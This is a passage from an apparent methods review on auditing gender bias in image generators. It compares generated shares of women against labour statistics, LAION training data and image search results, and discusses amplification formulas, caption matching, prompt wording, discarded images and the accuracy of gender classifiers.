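Official statistics usually don't provide a reference for prompts that don't name an occupation. Girrbach and colleagues tested 575 occupations, 1,405 everyday activities, 737 places and 500 objects, with prompts such as "a person and a" followed by the object. Labour tables don't record the gender of people who crochet, stand in a car park or appear next to a pillow, or of people who are competent or warm. The researchers had an official gender share for 365 of their 3,217 prompts, about 11%.

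For some activities, earlier social research can show at least the direction of the real imbalance. Girrbach and colleagues compared their images of household chores with a 1989 study of how couples divide the work. In that study, mowing the lawn was typically a man's job, and women appeared in about 15% of the images of it. Making the bed was a shared chore, yet women appeared in about 65% of those images. These comparisons are suggestive, but the study is old and describes only who usually does each chore, so it can't provide a percentage to subtract from the share of women in the images. Girrbach and colleagues suspect that the models exaggerate real imbalances in daily life as they do at work, but say they can prove this numerically only for occupations.

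### The same occupations in different countries

Contreras (2025), in *Automated Evaluation of Gender Bias Across 13 Large Multimodal Models*, collected both American and worldwide references for 75 professions, a third of them stereotypically male, a third stereotypically female and a third neither. Contreras also generated images of all 75 professions with 13 commercial models in July and August 2025. The table gives the results as women's shares, counting every image not judged to show a man as showing a woman.

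| Professions | Generated share of women | US reference | Gap (points) | Global reference | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stereotypically male | 7.0% | 18.9% | −11.9 | 15.5% | −8.5 |
| Neither | 31.7% | 50.2% | −18.5 | 47.3% | −15.6 |
| Stereotypically female | 77.5% | 83.0% | −5.5 | 80.3% | −2.8 |

Women's average share is about three percentage points lower worldwide than in the United States in every group, so the models look slightly less skewed when compared with the global reference. No gap changes sign. The last row supports Contreras's conclusion that the models amplify stereotypes relative to labour data, but only for stereotypically male professions. For stereotypically female ones, the models show fewer women than the real workforce has, which reduces the imbalance.

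Averages over 25 professions can hide larger differences in individual ones. In the American data, the least male of the "stereotypically male" professions had 51.5% men, close to an even split. In the global data, the lowest figure in that group was 62.3%. An auditor who tests only a few occupations can't assume that the American and global figures will differ by only three points.

In *The Digital Mirror*, Leppälampi, Hyrynsalmi and Vanhala (2025) built a reference from Statistics Finland's employment data for 2020. They chose only occupations with at least 300 workers and sorted them by women's share of the workforce into five groups of 15 to 20 occupations. In March and April 2024, they generated four images per occupation with each of two commercial generators, DALL-E 3 and Ideogram 1.0. They discarded unusable images, such as firefighters with hidden faces, which left 602 of the original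 680.

| Women's share of the occupation in Finland | Women in Ideogram images | Women in DALL-E 3 images |
|---|---|---|
| Over 90% | 98.3% | 46.8% |
| 60% to 90% | 64.8% | 8.9% |
| 40% to 60% | 48.4% | 3.2% |
| 10% to 40% | 34.8% | 0.0% |
| Under 10% | 7.6% | 1.8% |

Ideogram's share of women fell within the Finnish range in all five groups. DALL-E 3's share did so only for the occupations with the fewest women, and women appeared in 39 of its 311 images overall, or 12.5%. Both tools are now old, and the results don't measure gender skew in the image generators of 2026.

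Grouping occupations makes an audit less sensitive to errors in the reference, since an occupation listed as 73% women stays in the same group even if the true figure is 78%. It also makes it easier for a model to match the reference. Ideogram's 64.8% counts as a match for the second group, but it would be about 15 points too low if women held 80% of those jobs on average. Within a group, too many women in one occupation can cancel out too few in another, and four images are too few to check an occupation on its own.

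The Finnish classification follows the ILO's international standard, which helps other researchers repeat the audit with their own statistics. The categories would stay the same, but the gender shares might differ, and Leppälampi and colleagues acknowledge that some professions would fall into a different group in other countries. Their prompts also did not mention Finland, so Ideogram's close match is not evidence that the model learned anything about Finnish workplaces. An audit using another country's figures might have found a similar or worse match.

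### References retrieved by language models

Contreras used four language models (GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3 Sonnet and one from the search company Perplexity) to build the 75 references, rather than copying them from official tables by hand. The models looked for the percentage of men in each profession, mainly in BLS data for the United States and ILO data for the world, and Contreras took the median of their answers. The models did not always find a figure, so there were on average 3.2 estimates per profession for the United States and 2.4 for the world. One profession had no American figure.

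The answers for a given profession had an average standard deviation of 4.1 points in the American data and 5.4 in the global data. Contreras treats this as low, and it was low enough for the original purpose of confirming that the three groups of professions differed. The groups averaged 17%, 50% and 81% men, so errors of a few points could not have changed that result. Such errors matter more when measuring the signed gap for a single profession. If the retrieved reference is off by 5 points, a true gap of −5 can appear as zero or as −10.

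Agreement between language models is also weaker evidence than it looks. Four models may have learned the same number from the same web page, and if that page was wrong or out of date, all four will repeat the mistake. Readers cannot check the individual references because Contreras kept the full list of prompts private to stop developers from tuning their models to the test.

Language models are more useful for finding the right table than for supplying the number. An auditor can ask for the table's name, the exact category title, the country and the year, and then open the table and copy the figure. A few errors deserve particular attention:

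- The figure may be the share of men, not women.
- It may describe an industry instead of an occupation. Hospitals, for example, employ many people who are not nurses.
- It may belong to a broader category than the one requested, or to an earlier year.
- The official table may have no figure for that occupation, in which case the model's number came from somewhere else.

If there are too many reference figures to check each one, the auditor can check a random sample, plus the figure for every occupation on which the models disagreed or gave few answers, and report how many were wrong.

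References that researchers compile themselves need the same treatment. Gupta and Brown put the share of women among elementary school teachers at 74%, while the 2025 figure for elementary and middle school teachers is 79.2%. Their number is almost identical to the 2025 share for everyone in education, training and library work (74.4%). The share may have changed between 2023 and 2025, or the 74% may have been taken from the wrong row. A quick check of the 2023 table would show which.

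### Official figures are estimates too

The Current Population Survey interviews a sample of US households, so its published shares are estimates for the whole country. Table 11 gives them to one decimal place without margins of error, which makes them look more exact than they are. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, women made up 0.0% of 121,000 bricklayers and stonemasons in 2025 and 100.0% of 113,000 skincare specialists. There are surely some female bricklayers and male skincare specialists, but too few were in the sample to show up in these percentages.

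The share of women in a small occupation can also jump from year to year. Gupta and Brown use 34% women for judges. The 2025 table has 50.5% for judges, magistrates and other judicial workers, a group of only 57,000 people. A model that showed women in 30% of its judge images would be 4 points below the first figure and about 20 below the second. Sampling error and the wider category may each explain part of the difference between the two figures.

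Some sources do print the uncertainty. ArcticStat's *Occupation by Sex for the Civilian Employed Population* (2026), a copy of a US Census Bureau table, puts women's share of farming, fishing and forestry jobs at 15.5%, plus or minus 9.0 points, in an area with about 3,000 such workers. If a model showed women in 10% of its images of these workers, the gap would be −5.5 points, which is within the margin, and the true workforce share could be below 10%. In the same table, the margin for construction and extraction, which had about 21,000 workers, was only 2.1 points.

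Survey error for a large occupation such as nursing is too small to matter compared with the gaps that most audits find. An auditor studying a small occupation can average several years of the same table, which makes the estimate more stable but the reference less current. The average should exclude years in which the statistical office changed the category.

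## Building a reference from training data or other image collections

To tell whether a model learned a skew from its training images or added it, an auditor needs the share of women in the training images that match each prompt. No official statistics give this share, so the auditor has to find the relevant images, label the people in them by gender and count them.

Outsiders can build a reference from training data only if that data is public, as it is for the early versions of Stable Diffusion, which learned from LAION. Even then, the reference is incomplete, because Stable Diffusion reads each prompt through the text encoder of CLIP, a model that links images with text, and CLIP's training data is secret. Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, note that a comparison with LAION therefore can't show how much of the skew comes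 from CLIP.

The auditor also has to decide which training images correspond to a prompt. Few captions read "A photo of the face of an engineer", but many contain the word "engineer". Seshadri, Singh and Elazar found that this choice explained most of the amplification they had first measured.

### Amplification as a change in distance from 50%

Seshadri and colleagues studied 62 occupations in Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5, two models from 2022 trained on the English part of LAION-5B, about 2.3 billion captioned images. They used four prompts: "A photo of the face of a/an [occupation]", "A portrait photo of a/an [occupation]", "A photo of a/an [occupation] smiling" and "A photo of a/an [occupation] at work". Each model produced 124,000 images, 500 for each combination of occupation and prompt.

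For the training-data reference, they searched LAION for captions that named the occupation and sampled 500 images at random for each occupation. They labelled the generated and training images in the same way, keeping an image only if a face detector found exactly one face and CLIP assigned a probability of at least 90% to one perceived gender. When seven people labelled 200 of the images, CLIP's label matched the majority's for 98% of them.

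If G is the generated share of women and T is the share of women in the training images, both in percent, amplification for one occupation is:

A = |G − 50| − |T − 50|

A positive A means that the generated images are further from an equal split than the training images, and a negative A means they are closer. These are four results for version 1.4 and the first prompt:

| Occupation | Training share of women (T) | Generated share of women (G) | Amplification (A, points) |
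|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | 20.6% | 2.6% | +18.0 |
| Nurse | 88.8% | 100.0% | +11.2 |
| Accountant | 29.8% | 29.5% | +0.3 |
| Manager | 13.0% | 20.6% | −7.6 |

The formula uses two references: T, the training-data reference, and 50, the uniform reference, which determines whether a departure from T counts as amplification or its opposite. Managers get a negative score because the generated images are closer to an equal split than the training data is, although 20.6% is as far from the training data as 5.4% would have been. An auditor who only wants to know how far the model departed from its data can use the signed gap, G − T, which is −18.0 points for engineers and +7.6 for managers.

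A also has an upper limit. The score for nurses could not have exceeded 11.2, because 100% of the generated nurses were women. An occupation with an even split in the training data could score up to 50. A small amplification score for a very skewed occupation may therefore mean that the skew could not increase any further.

### Matching captions to prompts

Seshadri and colleagues first used all training images whose captions named the occupation, and amplification averaged 12.57 points for version 1.4. They then changed the training images used for comparison but kept the same generated images.

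| Training captions used for the comparison | Average A, version 1.4 | Average A, version 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| All that name the occupation | 12.57 | 12.07 |
| Those without gender words | 8.66 | 7.97 |
| Those most similar to the prompt | 6.76 | 6.01 |
| Those most similar to the prompt, without gender words | 4.35 | 3.59 |

Gender words are an important difference between captions and prompts. A caption describes an existing picture, and 59.5% of the captions in the sample included a word that revealed the person's gender, such as "woman", a pronoun or a first name. The audit prompts never include such words. People also seem to mention gender more often when it is unexpected. Among training images of mechanics, 68% of those showing women had a caption that gave the gender, compared with 30% of those showing men.

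By these figures, 176 of every 1,000 training images of mechanics show women and 824 show men. Removing the images whose captions contain gender words leaves about 56 images of women and 577 of men, so the share of women falls from 17.6% to 8.9%. Version 1.4 showed women in 1.6% of its mechanic images for the first prompt, so its amplification score drops from 16.0 to 7.3 points even though the generated images are the same.

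A word can also mean something different in a caption than in a prompt. Some LAION captions containing "president" referred to the presidents of a business association, a cricket board and a basketball team. Given the prompt "A photo of the face of a president", Stable Diffusion tended to draw a head of state, often an American one. Some captions containing "teacher" referred to a percussion teacher and a teacher sitting in a yoga pose.

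To find closer matches, Seshadri and colleagues used Sentence-BERT, a language model that turns each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. For each occupation, they kept the 500 captions closest to the prompt, its "nearest neighbours". This raised the average similarity between captions and prompts from 0.385 to 0.704, where 1 is the maximum. The captions for "president" now mostly belonged to pictures of world leaders, and those for "teacher" to pictures of people in classrooms.

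Sentence-BERT may have absorbed stereotypes of its own, which could affect the captions it selects. Seshadri and colleagues chose it over CLIP to avoid selecting the reference with the same encoder that Stable Diffusion uses.

### The engineer example

Seshadri and colleagues use rounded figures for engineers to show that measured amplification depends on which training images are used for comparison. Women appear in 25% of all the training images and 10% of the generated ones, so the model seems to amplify the imbalance by 15 points. But women appear in 40% of the training images whose captions give a gender and in 10% of those whose captions don't. The prompt doesn't give a gender either, and compared with the second group, the model shows no amplification.

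The round numbers are best read as an illustration. In the full results, women made up 20.6% of the training images for engineers. With the first prompt, they made up 2.6% of the images generated by version 1.4 and 10.6% of those generated by version 1.5.

The "paradox" in the paper's title refers to Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern seen in separate groups reverses or disappears when the groups are combined. The combined average can mislead because it depends on how many cases come from each group. The engineer example is a looser case of this. The generated images resemble only one of the two groups of training images, and the apparent amplification comes from comparing them with the average of both.

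Matching the captions does not make the generated images more balanced. In the example, women still appear in only 10% of the images generated for "engineer", compared with 25% of all the LAION pictures of engineers. The matched captions are the right reference for testing whether the model learned its data faithfully, while the full set is better for testing whether users see a more skewed set of engineers than the dataset contains. An auditor can easily report both, and a single figure is almost impossible to interpret without the rule used to select captions.

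### Amplification that remains after matching

With the best-matched captions, version 1.4 still had an average amplification of 4.35 points, though this varied by prompt. Amplification fell to 1.11 points for "face" and 3.06 for "smiling", neither significantly different from zero. It was still 8.72 points for "portrait" and 4.05 for "at work", both significantly different from zero. Seshadri and colleagues suspect that subtler differences between captions and prompts are responsible, but they don't identify them. The model itself or CLIP could also be responsible.

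They then removed the mismatch by using the training captions as prompts, with ten images for each caption. Amplification fell to 0.68 points, but many of the captions specified the person's gender, which limited how much the model could change it. When a caption contained a gender word, the generated person had the same gender as the person in the training image 98.41% of the time. For captions without gender words, amplification was 2.05 points, which is a better guide to how much the model itself adds. Both results are small but significantly above zero.

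People don't normally type web captions into an image generator, so the 2.05 points don't describe ordinary use. Seshadri and colleagues treat the experiment as a lower bound on amplification. It shows that the model can closely reproduce the gender shares of its training data when prompts resemble its training captions.

### Occupations that change sides

These averages leave out every occupation whose majority gender differed between the training images and the generated ones. For version 1.4 and the first prompt, that removes 14 of the 62 occupations. Eight of them, including surgeons, writers and bakers, went from mostly men in the training images to mostly women in the generated ones. The other six, including supervisors and graphic designers, went from mostly women to mostly men.

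Seshadri and colleagues exclude occupations whose majority gender reverses between the training and generated images because a reversal doesn't fit their definition of amplification. The formula also gives strange results for these occupations. Women made up 58.6% of dentists in the training images and 41.4% in the generated ones. Both shares are 8.6 points from an equal split, so amplification (A) is zero despite a fall of 17.2 points. For surgeons, the share of women rose from 30.2% to 82.5%, which the formula would score as 12.7 points of amplification, as if the model had exaggerated the original male majority.

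Leaving out these 14 occupations removes many of the largest departures from the training data. The generated share differs from the training share by an average of 30 points for the excluded occupations and 12 points for the 48 that remain. The exclusion barely changes the average of A, which would be 10.8 points with all 62 occupations instead of the published 10.2. A reader who sees only the average would conclude that the model moderately exaggerates the skew in its training data, and would miss that it reversed the majority for almost a quarter of the occupations.

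The prompt also affects which occupations are excluded. Women made up 29.2% of attorneys in the training images. They made up 42.8% of the attorneys generated with the "face" prompt, so A was −13.6. With the "portrait" prompt, the share was 9.4% and A was +19.8. With the "at work" prompt, it was 65.1%, so attorneys were excluded. Changing the caption rule changes T, which can also move an occupation across 50%, so the averages for different rules may not cover the same occupations.

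Five occupations (assistant, author, dentist, painter and supervisor) switched majority gender for all four prompts in both versions, and Seshadri and colleagues say more research is needed to explain this. An auditor who uses their formula should list the excluded occupations with their signed gaps, which remain meaningful when an occupation crosses 50%.

### Searching by image instead of caption

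Researchers can also search for training images by their content instead of their captions. In *Instructing Text-to-Image Generation Models on Fairness*, Friedrich, Brack and colleagues (2023) used CLIP to measure how well each LAION-5B image fitted the sentence "A photo of the face of a" followed by an occupation. Keeping only the images above a fixed similarity threshold gave them 1.83 million images for about 150 occupations. They then generated 250 images per occupation with Stable Diffusion 1.5, using the same sentence as the prompt, and labelled the people in both sets with FairFace, a face classifier.

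The model amplified the skew in the training images for 56% of occupations and reduced it for 22%. For the remaining 22%, the generated and training images were within four points of each other. Applying the same four-point margin to Seshadri and colleagues' results for unmatched captions gives amplification in 42 of 62 occupations (68%), for the same model and an almost identical prompt. The two studies used different occupations and classifiers, so the search method may not explain the whole gap between 56% and 68%.

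An image search can find a picture of a firefighter even if the caption never uses the word, and it can skip a picture of something else even if the caption does. But it can still confuse the meanings of a word. When Friedrich and colleagues looked for the face of a dishwasher, they mostly found kitchen appliances.

A more serious weakness is that CLIP's stereotypes can affect the reference. In a separate test, Friedrich and colleagues found that CLIP rates pictures of men as more similar to pictures of engineering than pictures of women. If it also rates photographs of female engineers as poorer matches for "engineer", the search will miss some of them. Women's share of the training images will then look too low, and the image generator will seem to amplify the skew less than it does. They set a low threshold to reduce this risk, but acknowledge that CLIP's bias may still affect their results.

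### Gender labels for a whole dataset

Both studies labelled only images related to occupations. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025) labelled the people throughout an earlier LAION collection of about 400 million captioned images. LAION distributes web addresses rather than the images themselves, so some become unavailable over time. The team used a copy downloaded in September 2022, which contained 375.7 million images.

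They built the labels in several steps:

1. A detection program drew a box around every person it found, 276.8 million boxes in total.
2. The team discarded boxes with a side shorter than 30 pixels, because automatic labels for such small figures no longer agreed reliably with human ones. This left 199.9 million people.
3. Three AI models that can interpret images labelled a sample of three million boxes as female, male, mixed or unclear.
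4. The team trained a classifier on 100,000 of those boxes, nearly all of which had the same label from all three models, and used it to label the rest.

The classifier correctly labeled 97.2% of the test images held back from that set, and 95% and 90% of the images in two outside datasets. The team suspects that the 90% figure is low largely because of errors in the human labels. In a further check on 648 images, the human annotators and the classifier sometimes disagreed about whether a picture was clear enough to judge or showed people of both genders, but never about whether a person was a woman or a man.

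About 42% of the boxes contained men and 35% women. This overall imbalance could lead a model to draw men more often when a user asks only for a person.

With these labels, an auditor can compute a training-data reference for any word that appears often enough in the captions, not just job titles. This helps with everyday activities and objects, which labour tables don't cover and which Girrbach and colleagues tested in their other study. The person boxes are public, but researchers have to request the gender labels and accept terms of use.

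Girrbach and colleagues used the labels to test how well the data predict a model's skew. Their word lists included 405 words from one list and, from a 2024 study of image search by Guilbeault and colleagues, 3,488 social categories such as "sailor", "client" and "homeowner". They kept only words that occur at least 100 times in LAION-400M. For each word, they took the captions that contain it, kept the images showing only women or only men, and calculated the share showing women. They also prompted Stable Diffusion 1.1 and 1.4 with "a picture of a" followed by the word, until they had 100 images with exactly one person of clear perceived gender or had made 500 attempts.

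The share of women in the dataset and the share in the generated images had a correlation of 0.80. A linear fit explained 64% of the variation between categories for version 1.1 and 63% for version 1.4. For CLIP models trained on LAION-400M, the figure was 57% to 71%, depending on which photographs the team used to probe CLIP's associations. Girrbach and colleagues summarise these results by saying that 60–70% of gender bias can be predicted from how often a word appears with pictures of women or men.

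The percentage measures how well the order and spacing of the categories carry over from the data to the images, not whether the shares match, so the other 30–40% isn't the amount the model added. A straight line can fit perfectly even when the model amplifies every imbalance. If a model moved every category 1.5 times as far from an equal split, 30% women in the data would become 20% in the images, and 60% would become 65%, but the data would still predict the images exactly.

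Curved relationships account for little of what the line doesn't explain, since more flexible formulas raised the figure by only one to three points. Indirect links between words may account for some of the rest. If "toolbox" often appears in captions with "mechanic", and pictures of mechanics mostly show men, a model may associate toolboxes with men even in captions that don't mention a mechanic. Girrbach and colleagues leave these effects to future research.

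Two features of the method probably weaken the match. The captions include those with gender words, which made a large difference to Seshadri and colleagues' results. Stable Diffusion was trained on parts of LAION-5B, whereas the reference comes from LAION-400M, a related dataset that the team expects to be similar.

All of the Stable Diffusion models in these three studies date from 2022. LAION could stand in for the training data of a closed model from 2026, but a gap between LAION and the model's images would not show that the model amplified a gender skew, because its real training data might have the same gender shares as its images.

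### Where the training data depart from the workforce

When a training-data reference does exist, an auditor can use it to split a workforce gap into two parts. If W is the workforce share of women:

G − W = (G − T) + (T − W)

The first part is the difference between the generated images and the training data, and the second is the difference between the training data and the workforce. The table combines Seshadri and colleagues' figures for Stable Diffusion 1.4 and the "face" prompt with the 2023 American workforce shares that Gupta and Brown used.

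| Occupation | Generated share of women | Training share | Workforce share | Images minus training data | Training data minus workforce | Total gap from the workforce |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse | 100.0% | 88.8% | 87% | +11.2 | +1.8 | +13.0 |
| Programmer | 0.2% | 23.0% | 22% | −22.8 | +1.0 | −21.8 |
| Scientist | 25.7% | 33.4% | 48% | −7.7 | −14.6 | −22.3 |
| Firefighter | 1.6% | 14.6% | 8% | −13.0 | +6.6 | −6.4 |

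The gap between women's share of the American workforce and their share of generated images is almost the same for programmers and scientists, but it arises in different places. The LAION pictures of programmers closely match the workforce, so nearly all of the gap arises between the training data and the generated images. For scientists, about two thirds of the gap is already in the training data. Adding more pictures of women to the training data would therefore address the larger part of the gap for scientists, but for programmers it would change data that already match the workforce.

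For firefighters, the two parts have opposite signs. Women make up a larger share of firefighters in the training images than in the workforce, perhaps because photographers are drawn to female firefighters. In the generated images, women's share is 6.4 points below their share of the workforce and twice as far below their share of the training images.

These training shares come from all captions that name the occupation, so some of the difference between the generated images and the training data is due to the caption mismatch described above. LAION also contains pictures from many countries, while the workforce figures are American.

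### Image search results as a reference

An auditor who can't see a model's training data can still compare the model's images with other pictures online. Image search results are a natural choice because someone who needs a picture of a chief executive may either search for one or generate one. The comparison shows which method gives the more skewed selection.

Researchers were comparing image search results with the workforce well before image generators became common. In *Unequal Representation and Gender Stereotypes in Image Search Results for Occupations*, Kay, Matuszek and Munson (2015) found that, compared with the real shares, the results exaggerated stereotypes and underrepresented women in general. According to the University of Washington's *Who's a CEO?* (2015), the study counted women in the top 100 Google image results for each of 45 occupations. Women were slightly underrepresented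 on average across occupations, but the shortfall was significant in a few, including chief executive.

Image search is a lenient reference for a model that repeats common stereotypes, because search results can contain the same stereotypes. Suppose women hold 30% of the jobs in an occupation but appear in 20% of search results and 20% of generated images. The gap between the generated images and the search results is zero, but both underrepresent women by 10 percentage points relative to the workforce.

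Search results also depend on what people like to see. Kay and colleagues found that participants rated results higher when they matched the stereotype of a career. A search engine that learns from its users' choices might therefore drift towards stereotyped pictures, even if the web offered a more balanced set. This preference can do harm, because the gender shares in the results could shift people's estimates of who does the job.

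The reference can also change quickly, because companies revise their ranking methods and new pictures appear. The university's account of the study, for example, shows pictures from searches in April 2015 beside percentages from searches in July 2013. A search made today may also return AI-generated pictures, in which case the auditor would partly be comparing one image generator with another.

An auditor who uses image search should record the search engine, exact query, date, country and language settings, and number of results counted. Saving the pictures too is safer, since nobody can repeat an old search. The auditor should also count and label people in the search results by the same rules used for the generated images. If one set includes group photographs and the other only single portraits, the difference in gender balance between them will partly reflect the type of picture.

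## Producing the images and labelling gender

The measured gender split in generated images can shift by tens of percentage points before an auditor compares it with any reference, depending on how the prompt is worded, which images the auditor discards, and how accurately people or programs label the rest.

### Prompt wording

A small change in a prompt can reverse the majority gender. When Seshadri and colleagues generated images of attorneys, the gap from an equal split was −40.6 points for a portrait of an attorney and +15.1 points for an attorney at work.

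The choice between near-synonyms in a prompt can matter almost as much. In *On Measuring Fairness in Generative Models*, Teo, Abdollahzadeh and Cheung (2023) generated about 2,000 images with Stable Diffusion from four prompts that all began "A photo with the face of". Human labellers saw women in 18.6% of the images for "an individual", 22.6% for "one person", 26.2% for "a human being" and 54.8% for "a person", so an audit that used only the last prompt would have found a nearly even split.

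Other studies found weaker effects. *Easily Accessible Text-to-Image Generation Amplifies Demographic Stereotypes at Large Scale* (2022) reports similar results for several templates and uses "a photo of the face of" because it gave clearer faces. Girrbach and colleagues began each of their 3,217 prompts in five ways and found only slight differences on average, though this average can hide large shifts in single prompts. "An individual" leaned towards men and "a person" towards women, as in the 2023 experiment.

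Adjectives in the prompt can also change the result. In *Beyond the Prompt*, Vandewiele, Synave and colleagues (2025) tested six open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. They asked for portraits of people in five hospital jobs, either with no adjective or with "aesthetic", "beautiful", "corporate" or "neutral" before "portrait", and generated 100 images for each combination. The table shows the job whose results varied most in each model.

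| Model | Job | Lowest share of women | Highest share of women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | Paramedic | 6% | 79% |
| SDXL | Paramedic | 18% | 80% |
| FLUX.1-dev | Surgeon | 33% | 95% |
| HiDream-I1-dev | Hospital director | 28% | 85% |
| Qwen-Image | Paramedic | 0% | 33% |
| HunyuanImage 2.1 | Cardiologist | 0% | 26% |

When the prompt included "corporate", 33% of FLUX.1-dev's surgeons were women, 17 points below an equal split. With "beautiful", 95% were women, 45 points above it. Whatever the adjective, all six models showed only women as nurses, and three showed only men as surgeons.

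The wording of a prompt also determines whether the images are usable, so auditors can't avoid the problem by finding a neutral template. Vandewiele and colleagues added "a portrait of" because "a surgeon" alone often produced a group. But Seshadri and colleagues got few female attorneys when their prompt included "portrait".

Fixing several phrasings in advance and publishing the share for each is safer. Gupta and Brown measured sensitivity to wording as the standard deviation of the share of men across their five templates. This averaged 9.6 percentage points for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 13.3 for Stable Diffusion 3 Medium. Some of that spread is chance, because each template had only 20 images per occupation.

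### Hidden changes to the prompt

A commercial system may alter a prompt before the image model receives it. *A Friendly Face* (2023) describes an extension to DALL-E 2 that diversified its output for prompts such as "a portrait of a teacher". *Evaluating and comparing gender bias across four text-to-image models* (2025) finds that DALL-E's gender shares differed markedly from those of the other models, and attributes this to hidden keywords that OpenAI adds to prompts.

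*Text-to-Image Models and Their Representation of People from Different Nationalities* (2025) found that the rewritten prompts averaged almost four sentences and often specified gender, race, ethnicity and age.

When a rewritten prompt includes "a woman", that wording largely determines the gender shown in the image, as Seshadri and colleagues' experiment with training captions showed. An audit of a system that rewrites prompts therefore largely measures how often the rewriter adds "woman" or "man". Its results are useful for describing what users see, but they are weak evidence of what the image model learned from its training data.

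Companies can also change their hidden instructions without notice, so the same prompt may produce a different gender split a month later. Vandewiele and colleagues used only open-weight models for this reason. An auditor of a commercial system should record the date and the system's version. If the system returns the rewritten prompts, the auditor can save them and report how many specify a gender.

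### Images that drop out of the count

Girrbach and colleagues generated 3,217,000 images and kept 2,293,295, or 71.3%. They dropped an image if it showed no person, if nobody in it had a clear gender, or if it showed at least one man and one woman. They also dropped a prompt for a given model if fewer than 100 of its 200 images were left. They kept about 94% of the occupation images, compared with 62% for everyday activities, 64% for objects and 76% for places.

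Simple bounds show how much the missing images could matter. If *g* is the share of women among the usable images and *d* is the fraction discarded, the share of women among all the images must lie between two values:

- If every discarded image showed a man: (1 − *d*) × *g*
- If every discarded image showed a woman: (1 − *d*) × *g* + *d*

The bounds are always *d* apart, which is about 6 points for Girrbach and colleagues' occupation images and 29 for their whole collection. *A Unified Framework and Dataset for Assessing Societal Bias in Vision-Language Models* (2024) gives counts for three older models, including the number of images that the labelling program could not classify.

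| Model | Women | Men | Not classified | Share of women among classified images | Possible range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 3 | 123 | 751 | 142 | 14.1% | 12.1% to 26.1% |
| SDXL | 12 | 1,001 | 3 | 1.2% | 1.2% to 1.5% |
| CoDi | 55 | 691 | 270 | 7.4% | 5.4% to 32.0% |

SDXL showed the smallest share of women no matter how the missing images are counted. DALL-E 3 appears to show women about twice as often as CoDi, but the ranges overlap, so the missing images could reverse that order. The share of women stays below 50% for each model in every case.

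These bounds are wider than necessary, because some discarded images, such as a picture of an empty room, show nobody whose gender could be labelled. Girrbach and colleagues dropped 302,829 images for unclear gender. A sample of these included people hidden by shade or clothing, small or blurred figures, isolated body parts, infants and nonhuman creatures. An auditor can calculate a narrower range by separately counting the discarded images that show people.

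Losing images distorts the gender share only if it affects one gender more than the other, and there is reason to expect that this sometimes happens. If the tendency to show men working and women posing also holds for gender-neutral prompts, a filter that requires a visible face could discard more images of men and raise the share of women.

Replacing the lost images doesn't solve this, because the new ones have to pass the same filter. In *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?*, Wei, Gulati and colleagues (2026) replaced every image without a detectable face until they had 1,000 faces for each combination of model and prompt. Prompts for a "fearful" person had the most rejections, because several models often drew people covering their faces with both hands. Readers can't see those losses in the final count of 1,000 unless the auditor also reports the rejections, as Wei and colleagues do. Vandewiele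 and colleagues replaced only 68 of 15,000 images, too few to affect their overall results.

Dropping mixed groups has a more predictable effect: it removes the most balanced images, so the rest look more skewed. If 40 of 100 images show only men, 20 show only women and 40 show one of each, dropping the mixed images makes the share of women 20 out of 60, or 33%. Counting each mixed image as half female makes it 40%. *Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image Generation* (2026), which studies images of two to four people, counts every face, which keeps the mixed groups but gives more weight to images with more people.

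Refusals create the same problem at an earlier stage, because the auditor never sees the missing pictures. If a model generates 50 women and 50 men, and a safety filter blocks ten of the women, the auditor receives 40 women and 50 men, so women make up 44% of the images. Retrying until 100 images arrive hides the refusals. If the auditor reports the number of requests, refusals and unusable images for each prompt, readers can calculate the bounds.

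### Ways of assigning the label

Human labelling is the most direct method, since perceived gender is what viewers see. Vandewiele and colleagues labelled all 15,000 of their images by hand. They found no androgynous figures, and agreed unanimously in the few cases where masks and head coverings hid part of the face. Annotators don't always agree. In *Do Existing Testing Tools Really Uncover Gender Bias in Text-to-Image Models?*, Lyu, Yang and colleagues (2025) had two annotators independently label 6,000 images from three models. The annotators' Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that allows for chance, was 0.86, where 1 is perfect. After discussing their disagreements, they classed 12.48% of the images as unusable.

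Larger audits usually label gender with software, such as the face classifiers FairFace and DeepFace, CLIP, or vision-language models like BLIP-2, which answer questions about a picture. Some also use a human check. *EquiSteer* (2026), for example, used GPT-4o for its full-scale results and had two people label 50 images per condition.

Lyu and colleagues compared seven automatic methods with their human labels. Six of them are shown here.

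| Method | Women labelled correctly | Men labelled correctly | Usable images kept | Unusable images rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 90.2% | 97.5% | 100.0% | 0.0% |
| CLIP, keeping only labels with at least 90% confidence | 94.3% | 99.7% | 19.1% | 98.1% |
| BLIP-2 | 88.3% | 98.8% | 63.7% | 38.3% |
| FairFace | 88.3% | 98.7% | 98.4% | 71.6% |
| MiVOLO | 81.4% | 98.8% | 98.9% | 15.0% |
| Face++ | 77.1% | 98.1% | 97.9% | 71.2% |

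Every method made more mistakes on women than on men, so each tends to lower the measured share of women. In the table, CLIP with a confidence cut-off has the best accuracy, but it discards four out of five usable images. For one model, Dreamlike Photoreal 2.0, it raised the average distance from an equal split from about 32 points to 40. Part of that increase may be chance, because few images per prompt were left. Seshadri and colleagues' 90% cut-off may also have discarded many clear images.

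Plain CLIP has the opposite fault and labels every image, including those without people. Gupta and Brown ran DeepFace with a setting that makes it return a label even when it finds no face. They say all 8,100 of their images had detected faces. That would be surprising, because two of their four Stable Diffusion models were among the three that gave Lyu and colleagues so many unusable images, though with different prompts.

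Lyu and colleagues built a better method, which rejects images that lack a clear face or show a second prominent person, then uses CLIP to label gender in the rest. Its bias scores were within 1.23% of those from human labels. They designed and tested it on the same images, so it may be less accurate on others.

### How well audits check their labels

A high accuracy figure may not carry over to a different set of images. In *Supplementary Materials for DALL-EVAL* (2023), Cho, Zala and Bansal report that BLIP-2 agreed with a human expert about gender in 99.2% of generated images, excluding those the expert couldn't classify. On Adience, a standard dataset of photographs, BLIP-2 was right only 82.4% of the time, and CLIP 65.8%.

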